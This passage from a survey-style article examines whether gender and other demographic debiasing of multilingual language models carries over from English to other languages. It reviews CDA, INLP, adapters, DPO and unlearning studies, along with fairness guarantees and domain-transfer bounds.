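Their measure of bias could also explain some of the 34% reduction in Thai. It averages the size of the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities, regardless of which sentence the model prefers. A model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the pairs and the alternative in the other half would have an ideal stereotype score of 50% but look very biased on this measure. Deleting a direction from the last layer can shrink these differences without changing which sentence the model prefers. Deleting a random direction for comparison would show how much of the reduction has this cause.

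More importantly, debiasing computed from English seemed to carry over better on stereotype measures than on other measures. SentenceDebias lowered mBERT's stereotype measure by 30% in German and 10% in French. When Shao and colleagues applied the same method to mBERT's occupation predictions, the gap between women and men narrowed by only 9% in German and 2% in French. INLP computed from English lowered the stereotype measure in German and Dutch, but in Gonen and colleagues' experiment it left gender almost as easy to predict as before in French and Spanish. The stereotype results may not hold for newer models. In Aya Expanse, SentenceDebias computed from English had almost no effect in other languages until Peng and colleagues compressed the representations.

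### How a model can stop stereotyping and still encode gender

Many features of a representation have little influence on the word probabilities behind a stereotype score. In an invented example, a model fills the blank in sentences such as "The engineer lost ___ keys". Its log-odds for "his" over "her" are

3 × (gender stated in the text) + w × (occupation)

Stated gender is 1 for a man, −1 for a woman and 0 if the text does not specify a gender. Occupation is 1 for an engineer and −1 for a nurse. Debiasing reduces w from 1 to 0.

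| Sentence | Probability of "his" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer lost ___ keys | 73% | 50% |
| My sister, an engineer, lost ___ keys | 12% | 5% |

The model no longer treats engineers as male by default. It still represents the sister's gender and now uses it more consistently, so an attacker could recover gender from the second sentence as easily as before.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the gendered words in a sentence together, turning "The actress lost her keys" into "The actor lost his keys". A model trained on both sentences still has to keep track of gender to predict the right pronoun, so there is little reason to expect CDA to reduce leakage in English, let alone in another language.

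A study of Maltese may show the same effect. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, applied CDA to BERTu, a model trained only on Maltese, and plotted its vectors for "tabib" (male doctor) and "tabiba" (female doctor). The two words remained far apart after debiasing. However, a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, and a useful model should distinguish the words because they differ in meaning.

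Whether remaining gender information matters depends on how developers use the model. A writing assistant that no longer defaults to treating engineers as men has improved, but a classifier that sorts job applications using the model's whole representation can still learn to use gender.

### Adding data in the target languages

Further training on English did little to reduce gender bias in a test on six Indian languages. Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, had models complete short sentences such as "[name] likes to ___", using women's and men's names. The score is the share of completions with gendered associations, from 0 for an unbiased model to 1 for a fully biased one. Hindi verbs can agree with the subject's gender, so the researchers made separate versions of the sentences for women and men. Native speakers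 corrected the translations.

For CDA, the researchers chose 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences containing words related to India, swapped gendered words and Indian first names, and machine-translated the results. The table gives average scores over Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. IndicBERT is a multilingual model made for Indian languages.

| Data used for CDA | XLM-R | IndicBERT |
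|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English only | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Test language only | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| English and the test language | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Further training on English data lowered XLM-R's English bias score from 0.78 to 0.61 but left its Hindi score at 0.83. IndicBERT's English score did not improve, so its results provide little evidence about whether bias reduction carries over to other languages.

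Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that English data alone gives a limited reduction in bias and that languages from similar cultures help one another. The amount of text may also matter, because data in the test language alone did no better than English data, and the more successful combinations contained more text.

Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also pooled languages in *Multiple-Debias*, training mBERT and XLM-R with CDA on Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They then added self-debiasing, which works while the model is in use. This method gives the model a prompt stating that the text discriminates against people, for instance because of their gender. It then lowers the probability, in the real output, of the words that this prompt makes more likely.

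In the best versions, gender scores were on average 2.2 points from 50% in mBERT, down from 4.7, and 2.0 points in XLM-R, down from 7.0. These averages cover the four languages other than English, all of which supplied training data, so this was not zero-shot transfer. Pooling languages did not consistently improve CDA itself. In mBERT, the average distance from 50% was 4.9 points with multilingual CDA and 10.0 with monolingual CDA, but in XLM-R it was 4.7 with multilingual CDA and 3.2 with monolingual CDA.

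Some scores became much worse. One version of the full method raised XLM-R's score for racial bias in Japanese from 3.3 to 21.7. Only one of the four ways of training tested improved the average for gender, race and religion in both models. The researchers used a single random seed, and most of the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese scores for race are multiples of 0.83, the step size of a test with 120 pairs. With a test that small, chance could produce many of the differences. Self-debiasing is also unpredictable. It more than halved mBERT's average score for religious bias in this study, but raised IndicBERT's average gender score from 0.83 to as much as 0.90 in the Indian study.

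### Debiasing adapters and lost accuracy

In 2021, Lauscher and colleagues used CDA to train only a small module added to the model, a gender-debiasing adapter called ADELE. They used only English data and reported that the reduction in bias carried over to six other languages. Vashishtha and colleagues object that this test measured bias in word representations. Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *MAFIA*, add that the test covered mostly well-resourced languages and did not check how well the debiased model performed on a task.

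Their own experiments show why that check matters. They trained adapters for gender, race, religion and profession, using longer lists of terms to swap than earlier work. They then had BERT rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. Without an adapter, BERT rated "A man is flying a plane" and "A train has crashed into a valley" at 1.25, and at 1.79 when "man" was changed to "woman". With the gender adapter, the ratings were 3.16 and 3.19, so the difference had almost disappeared, but the model now rated two unrelated sentences as fairly similar. Models with a single adapter gave much the same rating to almost every pair.

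MAFIA combines the four adapters through an additional trained layer, which largely avoids this problem. To account for both accuracy and bias, Jain and colleagues define a measure called useful fairness:

Ψ = ρ · (1 − Δ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's ratings and human ones, and Δ is the average difference in ratings when only the group mentioned in the text changes. BERT had a ρ of 0.78 and a Δ of 0.11, which gives a score of 0.69. MAFIA scored 0.77, with a ρ of 0.84 and a Δ of 0.07. Most of that improvement came from the higher ρ, which would have raised the score to 0.75 with no change in Δ.

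The researchers then debiased mBERT and XLM-R on English and tested them in French, Italian, Hindi, Tamil, Marathi, Gujarati and Swahili. Useful fairness improved in most of these languages. For Swahili, it fell considerably in mBERT but rose in XLM-R, possibly because the two models had different training data and methods. Useful fairness combines accuracy and bias, so improvements in it do not necessarily mean that bias fell.

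### What generative models lose in other languages

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of debiasing text-generating models in English. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two Aya models, each with eight or nine billion parameters. They evaluated the models in 20 languages, though each bias test was available in only some of them.

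One method was ordinary fine-tuning on 95,000 sentences from Panda, a dataset with text altered to counter demographic biases. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses prompts paired with a preferred and a rejected answer, and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The DPO dataset for bias had only 1,100 examples.

Fine-tuning on Panda lowered bias in other languages in nearly every case across three tests. It also made the models much worse at answering knowledge questions, reduced the variety of their writing and led them to answer more often in the wrong language. DPO lowered bias on all three tests only in the Aya models, and it worked better in English than elsewhere. It made their writing in other languages more varied but less fluent. After DPO training to reduce toxic language, Llama 3.1 stopped producing a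 toxic continuation of one German prompt, but its new continuation was no longer in German.

Some of the apparent transfer may come from this loss of ability. In one test, the model is given questions that the text does not contain enough information to answer, to see whether it relies on a stereotype. In English, training on the Panda dataset reduced Llama 3.1's bias only for age and gender, both of which the dataset covers. In Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, most other types of bias fell as well. Neplenbroek and colleagues interpret this as debiasing that spreads to other types of bias, but a model that understood the questions less well and chose answers at random would also show no bias on average.

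The researchers also looked for features of a language that predict how well debiasing carries over. For toxicity, the best predictor was the amount of text in that language on the web. The correlation was moderate and held for Llama and Gemma but not for the Aya models. For bias, the same correlation was significant in only one model, perhaps because the test covered eight languages besides English. Similarity to English in grammar, language family or geography predicted neither outcome. The researchers recommend debiasing in the language in which people will use the model, especially if that language has little training data.

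### Unlearning facts and stereotypes

Unlearning trains a model to stop producing particular content. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, applied it to Aya Expanse in one language at a time and tested the model in ten. Their basic method, gradient difference, minimises

−(loss on answers to forget) + (loss on answers to keep)

so training makes the unwanted answers less likely and protects the others. They also tried negative preference optimisation (NPO), which works like DPO with rejected answers only.

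One experiment used facts about two fictional authors, which the researchers had first taught the model in all ten languages. The table shows the probability the model gave to the correct answers before and after unlearning in English. (The researchers adjusted it for the length of the answer.)

| Test language | Before | After gradient difference | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
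| French | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Forgetting carried over partly to French and Indonesian and hardly at all to Hindi. Across all language pairs, it tended to carry over more between languages with similar syntax, although the correlation was modest (0.35 to 0.40).

Unlearning stereotypes in English, by contrast, led the model to choose fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. The test used multiple-choice questions, such as which person is likely to be "wealthy", where the options included "South Korean" as the stereotyped answer and "Unknown" as the neutral one. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues attribute the reduction to representations that the languages share.

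The training penalised stereotyped answers and rewarded "Unknown", so the model may simply have learned to choose that option whenever a question looked like the ones in training. Translated questions have the same format, so the habit would easily carry over to other languages. Without an extra term to keep the model close to its original behaviour, it gave neutral answers to unrelated questions too. In Japanese, neutral answers increased substantially whichever language was used for unlearning, and the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text. Repeating the test without the "Unknown" option would show whether the stereotypes remained in the model.

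Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, also used facts about fictional authors, and again a projection carried over best. Their own method, UNLEARN, finds directions in the model's parameters that encode the facts and removes them. Of the seven methods tested, only UNLEARN passed a statistical test of forgetting in Spanish after unlearning in English. In the models with multilingual training, the other six also failed the test in English, so their failures in Spanish are weaker evidence that unlearning doesn't carry over. FLAT came close to passing in English (0.084 in Llama 3, where 0.1 is a pass) but failed completely in Spanish.

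The writing system also mattered in the multilingual model Aya 23, where UNLEARN applied in English failed the test for Hindi and Chinese in their usual scripts but passed when they were written in Latin letters. When Lizzo and Heck removed only the directions that all the languages shared, the model lost the facts in every language. This is encouraging for projection, but signs of a person's gender differ between languages, unlike the content of a translated fact.

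### Low starting bias and translated tests

Many of these experiments start with little measurable bias to remove, so their results can easily mislead. In the Maltese study, mBERTu, a version of mBERT with extra training on Maltese, preferred the stereotyped sentence in 51.2% of pairs before debiasing and 48.8% after CDA. Galea and Borg count this as a reduction in bias, but both scores are 1.2 points from 50%. The study also used Maltese data throughout, so it tested whether methods designed for English work in Maltese rather than whether debiasing in English carries over.

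The researchers also measured bias with SEAT, which compares how closely a model associates sentences about women and men with topics such as careers and family. SEAT and the stereotype score often disagreed. For example, a fine-tuning method called GuiDebias raised mBERTu's stereotype score from 51.2% to 53.3%, which indicates more bias, but cut its SEAT score from 0.54 to 0.28, which indicates less.

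Larger models can also start close to the ideal StereoSet score of 50%. Before any debiasing, three of the four models that Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned averaged within about three points of that score in languages other than English.

A model can have a low bias score simply because it does not understand the language. On Zhou and Lu's measure, Qwen 2.5 scored 26.4 in Chinese and 13.0 in Thai. They consider the model's support for Thai inadequate and attribute the low Thai score to poor comprehension. If they are right, debiasing that damages a model's Thai could also lower its bias score, so studies need to report language ability alongside bias.

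Translation also introduces errors. CDA in Maltese swaps words from a list but does not adjust the verbs that must agree with them, and a quarter of the generated sentences that Galea and Borg checked contained grammatical mistakes. Test sentences can also be a problem, because the masculine form in French or German can refer to people of any gender. Reusens and colleagues acknowledge that their test sometimes treated this generic masculine as the preferred answer. A model might choose it because it is more common, rather than because of any stereotype about men.

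Even a perfectly translated test measures stereotypes from the country where it was developed, which for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet is the United States. In India, a surname often identifies a person's caste, and Vashishtha and colleagues list caste among the biases that future work should examine. English word lists that pair "he" with "she" or "Jewish" with "Christian" do not address caste, and a translated American test would not show that caste had been left out.

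## Whether removal makes decisions fairer in the target language

The argument for transfer ends with the claim that removing an attribute makes decisions about people in the target language fairer. The strongest theoretical support for this claim is a proof in the appendix of Elazar and Goldberg's paper. The proof covers a single dataset, so it could apply to Polish only if removal had already succeeded in Polish.

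### What complete removal guarantees

The appendix covers demographic parity (both groups receive each prediction equally often), equality of odds (both have the same true-positive and false-positive rates) and equality of opportunity, which requires equal rates only among people with one true label, such as "qualified". Elazar and Goldberg argue that a classifier meets all three definitions under these assumptions:

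1. No attacker can predict the attribute from the representation with more than 50% accuracy.
2. Both groups are equally large.
3. Both task labels are equally common in each group.

The argument for demographic parity is sound. If no attacker can predict gender from the representations with more than 50% accuracy, the representations must have the same distribution for women and men. A classifier that uses only the representations then makes each prediction at the same rate for both groups.

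The step from there to equality of odds contains an error. With balanced labels, demographic parity implies that the women's true-positive and false-positive rates have the same sum as the men's. The appendix concludes that the rates themselves are equal, but different pairs of numbers can have the same sum. In this invented counterexample, the representation of each job application is a single number, 1 for "recommended" and 0 for "not recommended".

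| Applicants recommended | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Unqualified | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Half of the women and half of the men are recommended, so an attacker cannot guess gender from the recommendation. Yet the true-positive rate is 90% for women and 60% for men, which could happen if the men's applications described their skills less clearly. Equalized odds would follow if the representation hid gender among qualified applicants and, separately, among unqualified ones.

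Partial removal gives a weaker form of the parity guarantee. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) use a standard result that processing data cannot make two groups easier to tell apart. So in balanced data, the shares of women and men that a classifier selects can differ by at most twice the leakage. If the best possible attacker reaches 55% accuracy, 5 points above chance, the limit is 10 points. The attackers that researchers train may be less accurate than the best possible one, so the true limit may be higher.

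When groups differ in size, a representation can leak demographic information without raising an attacker's accuracy. About 78% of the German biographies describe men. Suppose a representation sorts the biographies into two types. The first type makes up 40% of them and is 60% men, while the second is 90% men. "Male" is the best guess for both types, so the attacker's accuracy stays at 78%, the same as if the representation revealed nothing. But a classifier that selected the first type would select 73% of the women and 31% of the men. Giving the attacker equal numbers of women and men avoids this problem.

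### The cost when true rates differ

The third assumption fails when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the positive label. For a classifier with two labels that satisfies demographic parity, Zhao and Gordon prove that

error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ |base rate for women − base rate for men|

Suppose the classifier selects the same share p of both groups. Each group's error rate is then at least the difference between p and that group's base rate, because selecting more people than there are true positives produces false positives, and selecting fewer produces false negatives. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between the base rates, for every encoder and every debiasing method.

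It also means that the same removal can make decisions less accurate in one language but not in another. Suppose a company sorts Spanish and Polish job applications with one model, and removal works perfectly in both languages. The invented figures below show the best result that parity allows if the company selects 40 applicants from each group of 100.

| Group | Qualified | Selected | Fewest errors | Qualified applicants selected |
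|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, women | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 of 40 |
| Spanish, men | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 of 40 |
| Polish, women | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Polish, men | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 of 60 |

The classifier can still be perfect in Spanish, but in Polish it must make at least 40 errors. Selecting 20 from each group would reject 40 qualified men, and selecting 60 would accept 40 unqualified women. Parity also creates a true-positive-rate gap of 33 points in Polish, where a perfect classifier would have none. Testing the model only on Spanish applications would not reveal these problems.

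Whether these are errors depends on whether the labels are accurate. If Polish recruiters had wrongly marked qualified women as unqualified, the true base rates might be equal, and some of the "errors" would correct past discrimination.

Zhao and Gordon tested an adversary on the same census task as Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, with base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. The adversary received the network's last hidden layer. The last three columns are in percentage points.

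| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in predicted high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

A weight of 5 achieved most of the possible parity and added few errors. Raising it to 50 added many errors and almost no further parity. The gap in error rates between the groups barely changed. Zhao and Gordon prove that removal helps close this gap when the best decision rule is the same for both groups, and they attribute the weak result partly to differences between the groups' best rules.

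Allowing some leakage reduces the number of unavoidable errors. If the shares selected may differ by 20 points, the minimum in the Polish example falls from 40 errors to 20. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) allows some leakage because zero leakage can leave a representation with no useful information. Suppose the only usable difference between texts is whether they contain an emoji, and women write more of the texts that do. Any representation that records this difference then reveals something about gender.

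Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove more generally that removal cannot be both effective and harmless if the training and test data come from the same distribution. They call removal effective if it deletes information about the attribute that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it loses nothing that helps to predict the test labels. Ordinary training keeps gender information because it helps to predict the training labels, so it would help to predict the test labels too.

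The proof assumes that ordinary training discards information the task doesn't need, but Elazar and Goldberg found that real networks retained race and gender information even when trained on balanced data. Removing this information may therefore reduce task performance less in practice.

The theorem does not rule out that removal is harmless when the data change, as they do between languages. If gender predicts occupation in English biographies but adds no information in Polish ones, hiding gender could make an English-trained classifier more accurate in Polish. If gender is also informative in Polish, hiding it reduces accuracy there.

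### A bound on unfairness in a new domain

Perfect parity in English does not guarantee parity in another language. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can ensure demographic parity for every classifier and every population. Parity depends on how many women and men have each representation, and those numbers change with the population. The paper gives the example of university admissions, where the applicants change each term.

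Any limit on unfairness in a new setting must therefore depend on how much that setting differs from the old one. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, derive such a limit for the gap in false-positive rates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ(target) ≤ Δ(source) + ½d₀ + ½d₁ + λ₀ + λ₁ + 8√[(2V · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

They did not study languages, so applying their theorem with English as the source and Polish as the target is an inference. For a hate-speech classifier, the terms would mean the following.

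| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | Gap between the shares of women's and men's harmless tweets that the classifier wrongly flags |
| ½d₀ | Largest difference that a classifier of a certain type could find between harmless English and Polish tweets by women |
| ½d₁ | The same difference for tweets by men |
| λ₀, λ₁ | Errors of the best single classifier for both languages, on women's and men's harmless tweets |
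| Last term | Allowance for chance, where m is the number of tweets in each sample and V measures how flexible the classifiers are |

The λ terms are zero for this measure, because a classifier that flags nothing makes no errors on harmless tweets. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless English tweets by women and 8% of those by men. If ½d₀ is five points and ½d₁ is two, then, leaving aside chance, the Polish rates could be as far apart as 15% for women and 6% for men, widening the gap from two points to nine.

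For a real multilingual encoder, the bound is usually too loose to rule out any gap, however large. A classifier can usually identify a text's language from its representation, which makes ½d₀ and ½d₁ close to 100 points. The allowance for chance also exceeds 100 points for linear classifiers on a 768-number representation, even with a million tweets in each sample. The gap may still be small in practice.

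The bound is more useful as a guide to training. In the notation of the min-max objective, Schumann and colleagues propose

T − αA − β(D₀ + D₁)

T is the task loss and A the gender adversary's loss on the source data. D₀ and D₁ are the losses of two more adversaries, one for women's texts and one for men's, which predict whether a text comes from the source or the target. A single adversary for both groups could learn mostly from the larger one. All three adversaries use only texts with the negative label, such as harmless tweets. Equality of odds requires closer alignment between source and target, for women and men with each label.

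For languages, this would mean combining a gender adversary with separate language adversaries for women and men. Training the language adversaries would require some Polish texts labeled for both gender and task, so the method reduces the need for target-language labels but does not eliminate it.

The experiments transferred fairness between attributes, using census data and records of criminal defendants. In one direction, the source attribute was gender and the target was race, which the researchers reduced to white and non-white. The table shows gaps in false-positive rates, in percentage points, with 50 labelled people per target group.

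| Data and direction | Source data only | Target data only | Both | Both, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender to race | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Census, race to gender | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Defendants, gender to race | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Defendants, race to gender | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Alignment gave the smallest gap in 13 of the 16 combinations of data, direction and sample size. In the census data, its advantage disappeared when each target group had 1,000 people. These figures are optimistic because they are the smallest gaps the researchers found across the weights they tried.

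In the experiments, the researchers also replaced the adversaries in the formula with a penalty on differences between groups' predictions, which they found more stable. The source and target data had the same kinds of entries, such as education and age, so they were probably much more alike than English and Polish texts are.

### English debiasing and biographies in other languages

Zhao and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the fourth claim, using an older kind of model and a debiasing method without an adversary. They took word vectors trained separately for each language, debiased the English ones, and mapped the Spanish and German ones into the debiased English space. They trained classifiers to predict occupation from Spanish and German biographies. The table shows the average gap between women and men in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

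| Word vectors | Spanish biographies | German biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.6 (63.8%) | 10.4 (55.4%) |
| Mapped to English | 7.1 (61.5%) | 15.4 (56.9%) |
| Mapped to debiased English | 5.6 (61.9%) | 6.5 (54.1%) |

Debiasing English narrowed the gap in both languages. But mapping the Spanish vectors to French, with no debiasing, narrowed the Spanish gap further, to 4.3 points. The German results are especially uncertain because the reported percentages fit a test set of only 152 women, or about six per occupation if it covers all 27 occupations.

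In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained mBERT classifiers on biographies in each target language and compared them with classifiers transferred from English. The results suggest that learning a task from English can itself widen gaps.

| Target language | Gap, trained on target language | Gap, transferred from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| German | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| French | 8.8 | 9.0 |

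The comparison is rough because the transferred classifiers also received some target-language training and the researchers selected occupations differently for transfer. Still, the gap was wider in all three languages. In German, it grew even though accuracy rose from 72.7% to 76.2%.

Balancing the English data clearly did not ensure small gaps in Spanish. In the tests with word vectors, the researchers repeated biographies until women and men were equally common in each English occupation. The classifier then had a gap of 8.0 points in Spanish, compared with 2.8 without balancing. When the two languages' vectors were mapped in the other direction, the gap was 4.5 points instead of 3.5. The sizes of these gaps mean little, because the classifiers were right only 34% to 42% of the time in Spanish.

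### Bias in sentiment scores

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, studied classifiers that rate a text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They measured bias as the average difference in score between paired sentences such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating". Their benchmark is a difference of 0.12, equivalent to lowering the score by one for 12 of every 100 reviews that mention the disadvantaged group.

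For each language, the study compared a model pretrained and fine-tuned on that language with an mBERT model fine-tuned only on English reviews. The table shows how the mBERT model's bias compared with the single-language model's. The tests for race also cover nationality and immigrant background.

| Language | Gender bias | Racial bias |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Greater | About the same |
| Chinese | Greater | Not tested |
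| English | Greater | About the same |
| German | About the same | Greater |
| Spanish | About the same | Greater |

To find the cause, the researchers also fine-tuned mBERT on reviews in each target language. Most of the added bias was already in these models, so it came from multilingual pretraining. The English reviews mattered more for gender in Chinese and for race in Spanish. The direction of bias also varied. In Japanese, the single-language model had almost no gender bias, while both mBERT models favoured women.

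The multilingual models also had more parameters and used a learning rate 100 times larger, which could explain part of the results. The mBERT model fine-tuned on German reviews was an outlier. It often gave sentences about minorities the lowest possible score, and the researchers could not explain why.

None of these models was trained with an adversary, so the study doesn't test debiasing. Its results still mean that a company choosing a debiased multilingual model for German should compare it with an ordinary German model as well as with the same multilingual model before debiasing. Otherwise, debiasing might appear to help when it only reverses part of the bias that multilingual pretraining added.

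### Whether lower leakage predicts smaller gaps

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, measured leakage and performance gaps for seven debiasing methods, all in English. The two tasks were predicting sentiment in tweets, with race as the demographic attribute, and predicting occupations from biographies. In the tweet task, race was linked to sentiment in the training data but not in the test data. The table shows the attacker's accuracy, followed by the true-positive-rate gap in percentage points.

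| Method | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9%, 38.8 | 98.0%, 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7%, 14.4 | 97.6%, 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8%, 9.6 | 88.6%, 9.4 |
| Resampling (FairBatch) | 88.4%, 9.4 | 98.0%, 10.5 |
| Attribute given to the model (Gate) | 100%, 9.9 | 100%, 9.6 |
| Contrastive learning | 54.2%, 11.9 | 76.3%, 15.7 |

Contrastive learning hid the attribute best but left a slightly wider gap in the biographies than no debiasing did. Gate gives the model each person's group and balances the training data to keep the model from learning misleading correlations. It achieved small gaps although it made the attribute perfectly readable. Knowing the group can help a classifier interpret wording, for example if the same phrase expresses anger in one dialect and affection in another.

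Overall, the correlation between low leakage and small gaps was 0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies. Shen and colleagues conclude that there is little or no linear relationship. But these correlations are across different methods, including one designed to increase leakage, so stronger removal could still narrow the gap within a single method.

Adversarial training left plenty of information about the attribute, but it produced one of the smallest gaps on both tasks. On tweets, accuracy also rose from 72.3% to 75.6%. This increase fits the condition Jones and colleagues identified, because the link between race and sentiment did not appear in the test data. Adversarial training could therefore make decisions fairer in another language without fully hiding the attribute there, but only measurements in that language could confirm it.

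### Judging decisions or representations

These results support judging a system by its decisions alone. The decision harms a rejected applicant, whatever an attacker could read from the representation. Gate produced small gaps without low leakage, and the contrastive method had low leakage but still didn't produce small gaps. Developers who use leakage as their main measure might therefore reject a fair classifier or approve an unfair one.

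Testing removal with an attacker requires Polish texts labelled with gender. Measuring a true-positive-rate gap in the model's decisions also requires the correct task label for each text. Developers need results for each group as well as the gap, to detect what Jones and colleagues call "levelling down", where a gap closes because predictions get worse for some or all groups.

One of the two main reasons to measure leakage as well is privacy, which Shen and colleagues' results suggest is a separate goal. A company may store representations of users' messages or share them with another firm. Anyone with access to those representations and some labelled examples could train a model to infer users' gender or race, even if the company's own classifier treated everyone equally.

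The second reason is that other developers may reuse the encoder for tasks on which nobody has measured a gap. Low leakage limits how far any later classifier can depart from demographic parity, provided that researchers measure leakage with a strong attacker trained on Polish texts and that the new users resemble the people in those texts. It places no similar limit on true-positive-rate gaps, so developers would have to measure those again for each new use.
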